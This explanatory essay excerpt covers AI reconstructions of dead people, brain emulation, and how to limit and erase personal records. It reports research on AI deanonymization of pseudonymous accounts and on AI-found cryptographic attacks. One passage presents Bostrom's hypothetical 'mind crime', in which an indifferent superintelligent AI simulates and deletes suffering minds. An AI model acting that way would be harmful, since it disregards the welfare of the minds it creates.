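Kamenev found that the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests "with high accuracy". A few other close friends also felt his presence, and Kiriluk's mother treats the model as her son. Others disliked it, which Turchin attributes mostly to Christianity or to their views on consciousness.

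The praise is weak evidence that the model is accurate. It comes from the man who built the model and from friends who wanted it to work, one of whom had dreamed about it beforehand. No one ran a blind test in which friends had to tell its messages from Kiriluk's real ones. The model's written claim that it thinks the same thoughts as before is also weak evidence, because its instructions are to play Kiriluk and it would probably write that whether or not it was true.

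### What the records leave out

A 4,000-page file is a tiny part of what a person says in a lifetime. Turchin estimates that two minutes of speech fill a page, so 4,000 pages equal about 133 hours of talk. If Kiriluk talked for two hours a day from the age of 5 until he died at 47, he would have talked for about 30,700 hours, and the mindfile would amount to 0.4% of that. At one hour a day, the share would be 0.9%. Both figures overstate the share, because about a third of the file is scientific writing and some of the rest is other people's words. The file also leaves out thoughts he never expressed.

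A small share doesn't in itself rule out a reconstruction, because people repeat themselves. In the study by Park and colleagues, a fifth of an interview gave about three quarters of the benefit of the whole. But repetition helps only with what a person keeps doing or saying. If Kiriluk spent an afternoon alone, remembered it all his life and never mentioned it, an AI could only invent it, like the model trained on a diary.

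Another problem is that different minds can leave the same records. Turchin compares reconstruction to guessing a rule from its results. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, we infer the rule *n*², but *n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) gives the same five numbers. The rules first differ at the sixth number, which is 36 under the first and 156 under the second. Turchin assumes that the simplest rule is the right one, but he accepts that this assumption fails for a human mind. For example, one son may phone his father every Sunday out of love and another out of duty, and their phone records will look identical until something like the father's illness leads them to act differently.

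If two possible minds would have left the same records, an AI can't determine from those records which one was real, however much computing power it has. It can only choose the more likely one, based on data about other people. That choice will often be right about traits most people share, but it will be least accurate about whatever was unusual about this person, which is what a reconstruction is supposed to recover.

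The 33 facts help less than they seem to, because singling someone out is much easier than describing them. A phone number also picks out one person from billions without describing them. Turchin similarly notes that handwriting identifies the writer without showing how to reproduce the skill. He still expects a superintelligent AI to work backwards from such traces to what produced them. It might succeed, but only if the traces contain the necessary information, even in scrambled form.

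It matters which of two minds the AI picks, even if they behave alike in every situation on record, because a copy that goes on living will soon face situations where they differ. Turchin suggests ignoring how a person would have reacted to things they never experienced, since these reactions were never part of them. But a reconstructed person would face a new experience immediately, when they learned they had died. When Turchin and Sitelew told a model that someone had resurrected it, it lost most of its personality and fell back on science-fiction clichés.

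For these reasons, I don't expect records alone to bring back a particular mind, however good AI becomes. AI seems much more likely to produce a copy that fills the gaps with plausible inventions and satisfies friends and family. Even that may be bad for someone who objects to being copied at all.

### Copies that can be reset

Brunet offers a different reason to think that copies will fall short. An operator can save a digital copy, run it many times and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, whereas a person who insults a friend has to live with the result and may be more careful next time. Brunet conjectures that a copy whose mistakes can always be undone will slowly stop behaving like someone with something to lose, and that people who know the original well will notice.

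The conjecture has four conditions. The copy must have some information about whether its operator can reset it, and that information must affect what it does. Events must have lasting consequences for goals, resources or commitments that the copy takes into account. The judges must deal with the copy over a long period and look for signs such as caution, wear and reluctance to break a promise. Those signs must be hard to fake without giving the copy real stakes. Brunet first called the idea a theorem but withdrew that claim because an unused backup that the copy doesn't know about has no effect on its behaviour.

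Brunet proposes testing this with four groups of copies. Half the copies would believe that they can be reset and half would not, and within each half the operator would reset some and leave the others alone. Brunet predicts that the signs of caution and commitment will depend on what the copy believes and has at stake, rather than on what the operator can secretly do. Nobody has run the experiment, and Brunet knows of no study that has followed a copy for weeks or months to see when people notice that it differs from the person.

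The last condition looks the weakest to me. Language models learn from many accounts of people regretting things and keeping promises, so they may be able to fake the signs for a long time. Even if the conjecture is true, it offers little protection, because a maker who wants a lifelike copy could hide the reset button from the copy.

It would also be unfair to fail a copy for doing something the original didn't do, since people aren't consistent either. Brunet compares people to the weather. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day next year, but the climate is predictable. Similarly, a good copy would have the person's range of likely responses to each situation, given what had happened before.

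### Scanning the brain instead

An emulation would start from the brain, which holds the memories, so it wouldn't depend on what somebody wrote down. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it would require the wiring diagram and also molecular detail that electron microscopes mostly miss, such as which chemical signals each synapse uses. Researchers also need recordings of living neurons to set up the model and check that it behaves correctly.

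The largest complete map by late 2026 was of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) before compression. But the first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and if the cost fell by the same proportion again, mapping a human brain would cost about $50 billion.

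Computers are less of an obstacle. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, but nobody has a map of a real person's wiring to run on it. A wiring map wouldn't be enough either. Eon's simulated fly walks and grooms itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that it can't form a memory because it has no rules for changing its connections.

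Forecasts vary, and most of them predate this year's advances in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. The roadmap in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) is more ambitious and aims for a functional digital twin of the human brain in about twenty years. Even with a working model of a human brain, modeling yours would require data from your brain.

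A preserved brain is therefore the most sensitive record that a person can leave. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that scanning can take as long as needed once the tissue is chemically fixed, so the brain can be kept until methods improve, as letters can. Turchin and Sitelew suggest that a model made from someone's records could help check and repair their memories after cryonic storage. In Kiriluk's case, both the model and the preserved brain exist.

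Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model that learned from 900 minutes of detailed recordings of neurons in living mice as they watched films. The researchers kept the shared core of the model fixed and retrained only the parts that connect it to each animal. This approach predicted the activity of the animals' neurons better than building a separate model for each mouse. It is Turchin's argument applied to much better data: the more a model has learned about brains in general, the less it may need from one more brain.

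Similar work on people is starting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though its usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. EEG headsets and fMRI scanners measure brain activity far too coarsely for an emulation. Implanted electrodes can record single neurons, but only in small areas, so no existing recording is enough to rebuild a whole mind.

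### Whether a copy could suffer

A language model may have learned a simple way to produce the words of someone in pain without having whatever makes pain hurt, just as a novelist can write a convincing deathbed scene without feeling very sad. The Kiriluk model's random complaints are an obvious example. Turchin and Sitelew are almost sure that current models of this kind feel nothing.

An emulation's claim to feel pain would be harder to dismiss, because it would come from a copy of the process that makes a person say "that hurts." The emulation would be conscious if consciousness depends on that process, but not if it depends on living cells, and philosophers haven't settled which is true. Whether a reconstruction would be conscious could also depend on how the AI built it. Turchin imagines one running in a newly grown biological brain.

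Turchin and Sitelew insist that people can't consistently call a model their friend when it is cheerful and just a program when it is frightened. If a model is enough of a person to count as a resurrection, it can also be hurt. This rules out the comfortable view that a model could be a resurrected person but couldn't suffer, though it doesn't show that any model feels pain.

Bostrom raised the worry on a larger scale in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "mind crime". A superintelligent AI that was indifferent to suffering might simulate people in great detail just to learn how they behave. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the AI could create huge numbers of suffering minds inside its own computers and delete them once it had its answer.

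A poor copy of you that suffers is harmed if it is conscious, however little it resembles you. As Turchin and Sitelew note, someone in pain is still in pain after forgetting a childhood memory. This limits what deleting your records can achieve. An AI can make human-like minds to experiment on without your data, so deletion may change whom the victim resembles without preventing the suffering. Deletion helps most against an AI or a person trying to recreate you in particular.

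Whether the injury would also be yours depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Turchin distinguishes being exactly like someone, which a copy could achieve by degrees, from being that very person. The standard objection to treating these as the same is that an AI could make two copies. The copies would be two people, so they couldn't both be you, and neither would have a better claim than the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this but argued that what matters is whether someone's memories, intentions and character carry on from yours, not whether that person is you. They can carry on to a greater or lesser extent.

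On Parfit's view, you would have some reason to dread what happens to a very good copy of you, and much less if the copy is bad. If you think only your own continued experience counts, you have no selfish reason to fear what happens to either copy, though you might still pity them. Making a copy can also wrong you even if you feel nothing. Most people think it wrong to ignore a dead person's instructions about their body, and making a talking likeness of someone who refused to allow it seems wrong for much the same reason.

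Neither your consent nor your copy's settles the matter. Turchin and Sitelew argue that your consent counts as the copy's if the copy is similar enough to you. But a person can't normally consent to an experiment on someone else's behalf, and the copy may come to want different things. Asking the copy afterwards is no better, because a maker who dislikes its answer can reset it and ask again.

### Choosing under uncertainty

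People who store their records in the hope of being recreated want future AI to have their data. Turchin calls this plan C. Plan A is living long enough for medicine to stop ageing, and plan B is having one's body frozen. He compares plan C to a strange escape plan that a condemned prisoner hears about, with a 1% chance of success, and argues that it is worth trying if there is almost nothing to lose by it.

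Turchin's estimate of the odds rests on six conditions. The kind of identity that matters has to survive both copying and errors in the copy. AI has to appear, become superintelligent, be benevolent and choose to bring back the dead. Turchin gives each condition a probability of one half, for lack of better estimates, and multiplies them to get 1 in 64. The chance that the data don't survive lowers this figure, though he suspects the true odds are higher than 1%.

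For someone who objects to any copy, the same arithmetic gives different odds. The copy doesn't have to be the same person and the AI doesn't have to be kind, so three conditions remain, and the odds are 1 in 8. I wouldn't rely on either number, since giving each condition a probability of one half is arbitrary and the conditions aren't really independent. Still, it should be easier to make an unwanted copy than to resurrect someone successfully.

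Turchin also argues that refusing would leave any copies of you in the control of a hostile AI, because a benevolent AI would respect your refusal and a hostile one would ignore it. This is true of a written refusal, but deleting records or leaving no preserved brain makes copying you harder for both kinds of AI. Refusing also prevents only the copies a benevolent AI would have made, without adding any hostile ones, and that is a loss only if you wanted those copies or think you might be one of the copies yourself.

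Whether to preserve or withhold personal data depends on which mistake you would regret more. If missing even a small chance of coming back seems terrible, it makes sense to keep records of things no AI could guess. If being recreated badly, or by the wrong maker, seems worse, the most important steps are refusing brain preservation and being careful about who stores detailed recordings from any brain implant. The next step is to avoid compiling data about yourself, such as the long, candid self-description with the main facts at the top that Turchin recommends to people who want to be copied.

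Either way, it is worth writing down what you want so that your friends don't have to guess, as Kiriluk's did. The instructions can be conditional. For example, they might allow a private model for relatives but forbid a public one, or allow an emulation only if the law protects it from abuse. They won't stop a hostile superintelligence, but they may well influence a friend who is wondering whether you would have minded.

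I wouldn't destroy family letters and photographs only to guard against an AI in the distant future, because you would certainly lose them for a speculative benefit. The case for limiting private messages and voice recordings is stronger, because people can already use those to imitate you.

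## Limiting the records that could be used

Private messages and voice recordings are among the records that could be used to make a copy of someone. A record becomes harder to control once it exists, and hardest once several people have it, so the first step is to find out who holds which records.

### What exists and who holds it

Public posts reveal a person's opinions, interests and how they speak in public. Search engines, web archives and AI companies may have copies of these posts. Deleting a post prevents further copying from the original platform but doesn't remove the copies that others have already made.

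Private messages are more revealing, and people can collect them in bulk. Wellyanto and colleagues used an archive of messages from six services, almost two thirds of them from Facebook Messenger. Privacy laws such as the GDPR require platforms to let users download their data, so a thief who gets into an account may be able to download years of it at once. Messages also show how someone behaves with different people. An early version of the team's impersonator that used only WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. Users can delete old conversations from their own accounts and set new ones to disappear.

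Conversations with a chatbot can be as candid as a diary, and the company that runs the chatbot usually stores them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the memory feature can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, so ChatGPT may retain details from emails that the user never pasted into it. Users can review and remove these memories, disconnect the apps and delete their chats. But according to BGR's *ChatGPT Leak Hints User-To-User DMs Are Coming Soon*, a court hearing a case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep chats that users had deleted, and later relaxed the order. That summer, users also found that Google Search had indexed chats they had shared.

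People leave recordings of their voice and face on relatives' phones, in voicemail greetings and in video meetings their employer records. Anyone making a digital replica needs this material. You can make old videos private, switch to a standard voicemail greeting and ask colleagues to record meetings only when they have a reason.

Phone companies, app makers, shops and card issuers hold location and purchase records. These records can reveal your routines, health or religion but not how you talk, so they are more useful to an insurer than to an impersonator. If you refuse apps access to your location and use fewer loyalty cards, fewer companies will hold these records, though your phone company will still know roughly where your phone is and your bank will know which shops you paid.

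Testing companies, hospitals and laboratories hold genetic data. It is almost useless for predicting what a person would say in a conversation, but Turchin includes it among the materials for a future reconstruction. You can't change your DNA after a leak, and a sibling who takes a test reveals about half of yours. The simplest precaution is not to take a consumer test, and people who have taken one can ask the company to delete the results and destroy the sample. Makers of brain-sensing headsets and implants may hold neural recordings, so another precaution is to check where a device sends its data before using it.

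Employers, schools and doctors keep files that the people described in them may never have seen, and friends keep messages, photos and videos. People can't limit these records by being careful with their own accounts.

### Why a pseudonym no longer keeps records apart

Many people post under their own name in one place and under a nickname in another, where they discuss their health, marriage or employer. This used to protect their privacy fairly well, because connecting the two names took a skilled investigator hours and hardly anyone was worth the effort.

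AI has made it cheap to identify people from anonymized online profiles. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and asked who it was. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It sometimes declined to guess, but when it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Running the agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

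In a larger test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted matches were correct, their system found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

These people were easier to identify than the average user. They had openly linked their accounts to their names, so they probably weren't hiding much in their posts. Lermen and colleagues warn that the recall they measured may overstate the recall for people who want to stay anonymous. They expect precision to fall less, since a careful attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

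People who have posted more are much easier to identify. In a test that used only Reddit users' comments about films, the system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision. A few details can be enough to single someone out, even without AI. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier findings that postcode, birth date and gender together identify 87% of Americans, and that four points in time and space identify 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. AI adds the ability to find such details in ordinary prose.

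Starting again under a new name does not always prevent a person's new posts from being linked to their old ones. In one study, researchers split Reddit users' histories into an older and a newer part, with a year's gap between them, and their system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's main account and a secret one, so the share matched in practice may be lower.

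People can still be identified from a text after their names are removed. Anthropic published interviews with scientists, with parts redacted to protect the participants. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believe they got nine right, though they could only check the matches by hand.

Linking all of a person's accounts in one file makes it easier to imitate them against their wishes. An account under a nickname may hold their most candid writing, and a simulation that includes it will contain much more about them than one built from a LinkedIn page. The links can also be wrong. At 90% precision, one match in ten attaches a stranger's posts to someone, and an insurer's model of that person could then include an illness they never had.

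Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can stop their models from being used to identify people behind pseudonyms, because the tasks involved, such as summarising and searching, look harmless. Platforms can limit bulk downloads, which may slow the process. A pseudonym still hides you from a colleague who is casually browsing. Posting fewer personal details under any one name and deleting accounts you no longer use is better protection against anyone willing to spend four dollars to identify you.

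### What correspondents hold

The lead author sent only 38.9% of the messages in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive. Other people wrote most of the rest, about 265,000 messages, and couldn't have removed them by deleting their own accounts.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's conversations in Apple Messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The user has to install it and grant it several permissions, including access to the whole disk. The other people in those conversations don't have to agree. In Sataua (2026), *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, the security expert Paul Walsh objects that they "will never be notified", and they cannot opt out. The plugin can also analyse the archive to summarise whom the user talks to and about what, which The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*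 describes as more revealing than help with writing a text.

OpenAI has set some limits on ChatGPT's access to messages. Sataua reports that ChatGPT reads them only when the user's request requires them, and that it doesn't index or upload the whole history. Conversations with ChatGPT stay on the Mac by default, but if the user saves one to the cloud, any messages in it go there too. They may stay there until the user deletes them, and may feed into ChatGPT's memories. Even when a conversation is stored on the Mac, not all the processing happens there. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that OpenAI processes the conversation whenever someone uses ChatGPT.

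Some critics compare the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks this goes too far, because the feature is off until the user turns it on. That is a fair defence of how OpenAI treats its own users, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the people those users write to, for whom someone else's consent makes little difference.

A friend could always take a screenshot of your messages, which is why Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the issue "a human trust problem". A search tool adds to the risk because it makes years of forgotten messages available at once, not just one exchange that somebody thought worth saving. A friend who uses one may not mean any harm, or even realise that it can read your messages as well as theirs.

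As a partial remedy, companies that run messaging services could notify the other person when someone connects an AI, let that person refuse for a particular conversation and allow them to withdraw access later, as Wellyanto and colleagues suggest. The dating apps Tinder and Hinge already go further in one respect, because when users export their messages, the file leaves out everything the other party wrote. But a messaging company can't enforce such rules when software reads a copy from the user's own disk, as the Apple Messages plugin does.

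Until that changes, you have to rely on the people you write to. You can ask close friends not to connect your conversations to an AI, turn on disappearing messages, and discuss the most sensitive things in person. These steps don't protect old messages held by people you've lost touch with.

### Comparing the technical choices

Each of the common measures stops some people from getting a record and leaves it open to others.

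| Measure | Works against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording something | Everyone, including future AI | Someone else records it, or an AI infers it from other facts |
| Short automatic deletion | Later thieves, a company's future owners, future AI | Someone makes a copy or backup before the timer runs out |
| Keeping data on your own device | Online services and anyone who hacks them | Someone gets into the device, or an app or backup sends the data elsewhere |
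| End-to-end encryption | The network operator and the messaging company | Either person, or software on their device, passes on the readable text |
| Altering images or voice (cloaking) | Copying tools that the cloak's makers anticipated | A newer tool ignores the changes, or the copier finds an unaltered photo |

Not recording something is the most reliable protection, but it requires the greatest sacrifice, because people want to remember their lives and keep in touch. Automatic deletion is often a good compromise. Most messages are no longer needed after a week, and if the phone deletes them then, a thief who breaks into it next year will find only a week's worth. This still depends on the recipient not keeping copies during that week, and on their phone not backing the messages up elsewhere.

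Keeping data on your own device works best when nothing else on it sends the data away. Apple, for example, planned to build message search into its assistant in autumn 2026, and Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends this over the OpenAI plugin. Complex requests would go to Apple's servers, which are designed so that Apple can't see the requests. This would keep the messages from OpenAI but still wouldn't require the sender's consent.

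With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices hold the keys to read a conversation. This is very effective against a company that wants to mine its users' messages, because the company never has them in readable form. It doesn't control what recipients do with messages after reading them. It also doesn't necessarily hide who wrote to whom and when, and an observer can often guess from this alone that two people are close.

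Cloaking tools make small changes to a photo or recording, ideally too small for people to notice, that cause an AI to learn the wrong features of a face or voice. Someone who wants to copy a face can save a cloaked photo and wait for a tool that the cloak doesn't fool, and the owner can't update the cloak on that saved copy. Older, uncloaked photos are also often already online. Text is even harder to protect because a reader will notice a changed word, and Wellyanto and colleagues describe cloaking for text as unproven. Cloaking may be worth using on a new photo that you have to publish, but it isn't a good reason to publish a photo you could keep private.

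### Encryption that has to last for decades

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can keep it until they find a way to read it. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* calls this a "store now, decrypt later" attack. It threatens an archive that could help someone imitate you in 2050, but not a secret that matters only until next month.

The kind of encryption protecting the archive matters a great deal. Symmetric encryption locks and unlocks data with the same secret key, so it suits a disk that one person both locks and unlocks. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Two people who have never met don't share a secret key, so they need public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can unlock it. One such method, RSA, relies on the fact that computers can easily multiply two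 large prime numbers but struggle to recover them from the product.

Many systems combine the two. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how AES encrypts the file, RSA encrypts the AES key, and the encrypted key accompanies the file. If someone copies both today and breaks the RSA key twenty years later, they can recover the AES key without attacking AES itself.

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other widely used public-key methods, though nobody has built one. It would weaken AES much less, and a longer key can make up for the difference. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs messages to prove who sent them. According to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*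 (2026), NIST plans to deprecate RSA in 2030 and disallow it in 2035.

Several results from 2026 have made people wonder whether AI will break encryption before quantum computers do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. An unreleased Claude model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It reduces the work needed to recover a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

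The HAWK result exposes no stored secrets, because nobody had deployed HAWK and signature schemes don't hide data. Breaking one lets an attacker impersonate you by forging messages in your name, but not read your old messages. The result does weaken the assumption that a method must be sound because experts have studied it for a few years, since the attack mostly applied known techniques more thoroughly than people had before.

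In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). According to Eisele, the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years). Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, so this was an engineering advance and did not reveal a new weakness in RSA.

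RSA keys now have at least 2,048 bits, and *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a number of that size is about 35 billion times harder to factor. At the speed of Weis's run, it would take around a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. The estimate is rough, but even with a large error, factoring such a key would still be impractical. But Google DeepMind's AI agents have found ways to make attacks on older, 1,024-bit keys cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). If somebody has already copied a file that you encrypted with one of these older keys, re-encrypting your copy with a stronger key won't protect theirs.

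A third result concerns the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In November, Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems, called structured lattices, that underlie them. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expects others to improve the attack, but still recommends moving to the new standards, at the highest security level an application can support. It also encourages hybrids that combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

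AES has resisted attack better. Claude also sped up the best attack of its kind on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, but the attacker would first need the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that symmetric ciphers are messy by design, so extra intelligence may not help much to break them. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut, and few people have searched these structures for weaknesses, so more remain for AI to find.

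The safest choice for a personal archive is symmetric encryption with a long random passphrase and no public-key step. For messages, which need a public-key step, a service that uses a post-quantum hybrid is better than one that relies on older methods alone. Neither approach is guaranteed to still be secure in 2060, but nobody will be able to decrypt a message that both people deleted before anyone else copied it.

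### Fifteen years of records: an example

Suppose Ines has used the same email account since 2011. She has chat histories on four services, a public profile under her own name and an old forum account under a nickname. She doesn't want anyone to build an imitation of her, but she wants her children to have her letters and photos.

She should first secure her email account with a new password and a second login step, because whoever controls it can usually reset her other passwords and download everything. The same evening, she can stop the archive from growing by disconnecting her email from AI assistants, turning off ChatGPT's memory and its use of her chats for training, and setting new messages to disappear after a week or a month.

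Before deleting anything, she saves the letters and photos she wants to keep. She encrypts them on a drive that stays offline and leaves the passphrase on paper where her children will find it. She doesn't keep the full archive from every service, because that would put fifteen years of her life in one folder that someone could use to imitate her. If she has to download a full archive to get the letters and photos, she deletes the archive afterwards.

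She then turns to her private messages, voice notes and AI chats. These are the most useful records for an impersonator, and fewer people have copies of them than of her public posts. She starts with the last eight years, because adding older messages did not improve the imitation of the volunteer in *Individual Turing Test*. She can leave older messages until later, but they still matter if she worries that a relative might want to recreate her as she was at thirty.

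She then turns to the forum account. Perhaps nobody has connected it to her yet, so deleting its most personal posts now could keep them out of a later profile. She leaves the posts under her own name for last, because others have had years to copy them and she wrote them for strangers to read.

Ines can't write to everyone she has ever messaged, but she doesn't need to. Her archive is probably as uneven as Wellyanto and colleagues', in which half of the conversations had five messages or fewer and the longest had 10,004. So she asks the five or six people she writes to most to delete old threads and keep AI tools out of the rest. Some will forget, and one may refuse because the messages are their memories too.

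That leaves the companies and data brokers that hold records she can't delete herself, and for those she will have to make formal requests.

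## Getting stored data erased

Ines's rights to have companies delete their records about her depend on where she lives and how each company got the data. If a request succeeds, the company deletes the data, including any copies and backups covered by the law or its own promise. Deleting the data doesn't remove what an AI model has already learned from it; that requires different methods.

### The right to erasure in Europe

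Article 17 of the GDPR requires a controller to erase a living person's data on request if at least one of six grounds applies.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | A shop still has recordings of a phone complaint that it settled years ago |
| The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground | A user let a chatbot company study their chats and has changed their mind |
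| The person successfully objects, or objects to direct marketing | A retailer uses a customer's purchases to predict which adverts will work on them |
| The controller used the data unlawfully | A company collected someone's posts about their health with no legal basis |
| Another law requires erasure | A national law limits how long an employer may keep camera footage |
| An online service collected the data from a child, based on consent | An adult wants a social network to delete what they posted at 13 |

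The right ground for an erasure request depends on the controller's legal basis for using the data, which its privacy notice should state. If the controller relies on consent, the person can withdraw it. If it relies on its own "legitimate interests", the person has to object, and the controller can refuse by showing compelling reasons that outweigh the person's, unless the objection is to direct marketing.

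A controller may also keep data that it needs for one of five purposes, which the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists as free expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. National law can further restrict the right to erasure. Each exception covers only the data that its purpose requires, so a bank that has to keep payment records for the tax authorities can't use that duty to justify keeping a customer's conversations with its chatbot.

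The controller has one month to respond. It can take up to two more months, but must tell the person about the extension within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court.

Under Article 19, the controller must also report the erasure to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must name those recipients if the person asks, and asking is often the only way to find out who else has a copy.

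The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the digital omnibus. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal left Article 17 unchanged but would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and people can't demand the erasure of data outside that definition. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council kept the existing definition. None of this is law yet, and negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position.

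The omnibus could still affect erasure through its rules on AI training. A May 2026 draft seen by Agence Europe would let developers use some sensitive data to build AI, though not data from users' prompts. It also covered cases where erasing such data is impossible. For someone worried about imitation, a rule that lets some data stay in AI systems could matter more than the wording of Article 17.

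### Where organisations fall short

The European Data Protection Board brings together Europe's national data protection regulators. For its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 regulators asked organisations how they handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations replied. Almost two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as "average".

Many organisations don't know where all their data are. Seventeen regulators found controllers whose procedures for handling erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. One controller assumed that erasure didn't cover emails, and many left out backups without giving a reason.

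Some organisations have only appeared to erase data. Some let people delete their profile or app but kept the account and other data in their internal systems. Others anonymised records instead of deleting them, and did it badly, for example by masking only part of the information. Removing someone's name from their messages isn't enough to stop an imitation, because the messages still contain their opinions and way of writing. These can also be enough to identify them.

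The regulators that ran enforcement actions found most refusals to erase data justified. However, more than a dozen regulators reported trouble with the exceptions, which some controllers applied without looking at the individual case.

These results are weak evidence about AI companies and data brokers. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations, fewer than one in ten replied, and 431 of the replies came from public bodies such as town councils. Most organisations that replied had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Someone who writes to a small organisation may be the first to ask, so the request should cite Article 17 and the one-month deadline.

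### One request to every data broker

Asking companies one at a time to delete data doesn't work well against data brokers, since most people couldn't name one. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) defines a data broker as a company that gathers and sells information about people who didn't give it that information directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, about a quarter of the brokers registered in California reported that no Californian had asked them to delete data, although state law already allowed such requests.

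California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered data brokers. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days, and a person may wait up to 90 days for a result. Benesch's *The Era of Centralized Deletion Is Here* (2025) puts the penalty at $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests could owe $2 million a day.

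Brokers compare hashes to find a person's records without seeing everybody else's details. A hash is a scrambled code that a computer calculates from data such as an email address, and the same address always gives the same code. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) explains that the broker first puts its own records into a standard format, then hashes them and looks for matches. If someone enters only their current email address, the broker may miss records filed under an old one, because the two addresses produce different hashes. Entering more identifiers therefore helps, including optional ones such as a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number.

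DROP had received more than 345,000 requests by mid-July and 450,000 by 7 August. By then, 30% of brokers had begun processing them, according to the privacy association IAPP. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) counts over 550,000 people by the start of October, about 1.4% of California's population, and more than 650 brokers. Of these people, 99% had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100.

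The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since one deletion out of 650 is enough to count. Deletions by a hundred brokers are an achievement, because hardly anyone would write a hundred letters. But both figures rely on the brokers' own reports. CalPrivacy also calls them results for the first three months, although it published them only about two months after processing began. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents to help test whether brokers comply.

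Data brokers registered in California must declare, among other things, whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year. Anyone can look this up, so the register is also useful to people outside California if the entries are accurate. There is some reason to doubt that they are. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned brokers that the agency had found incorrect information in their registrations.

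DROP doesn't cover information from public records or information that a person gave a company directly, such as ChatGPT conversations, dating app messages and a shop's order history. To get data they gave a company erased, Californians have to ask each company separately under the state's general privacy law. That law covers only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and it has exceptions, for example for security and legal duties.

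### Where no such law applies

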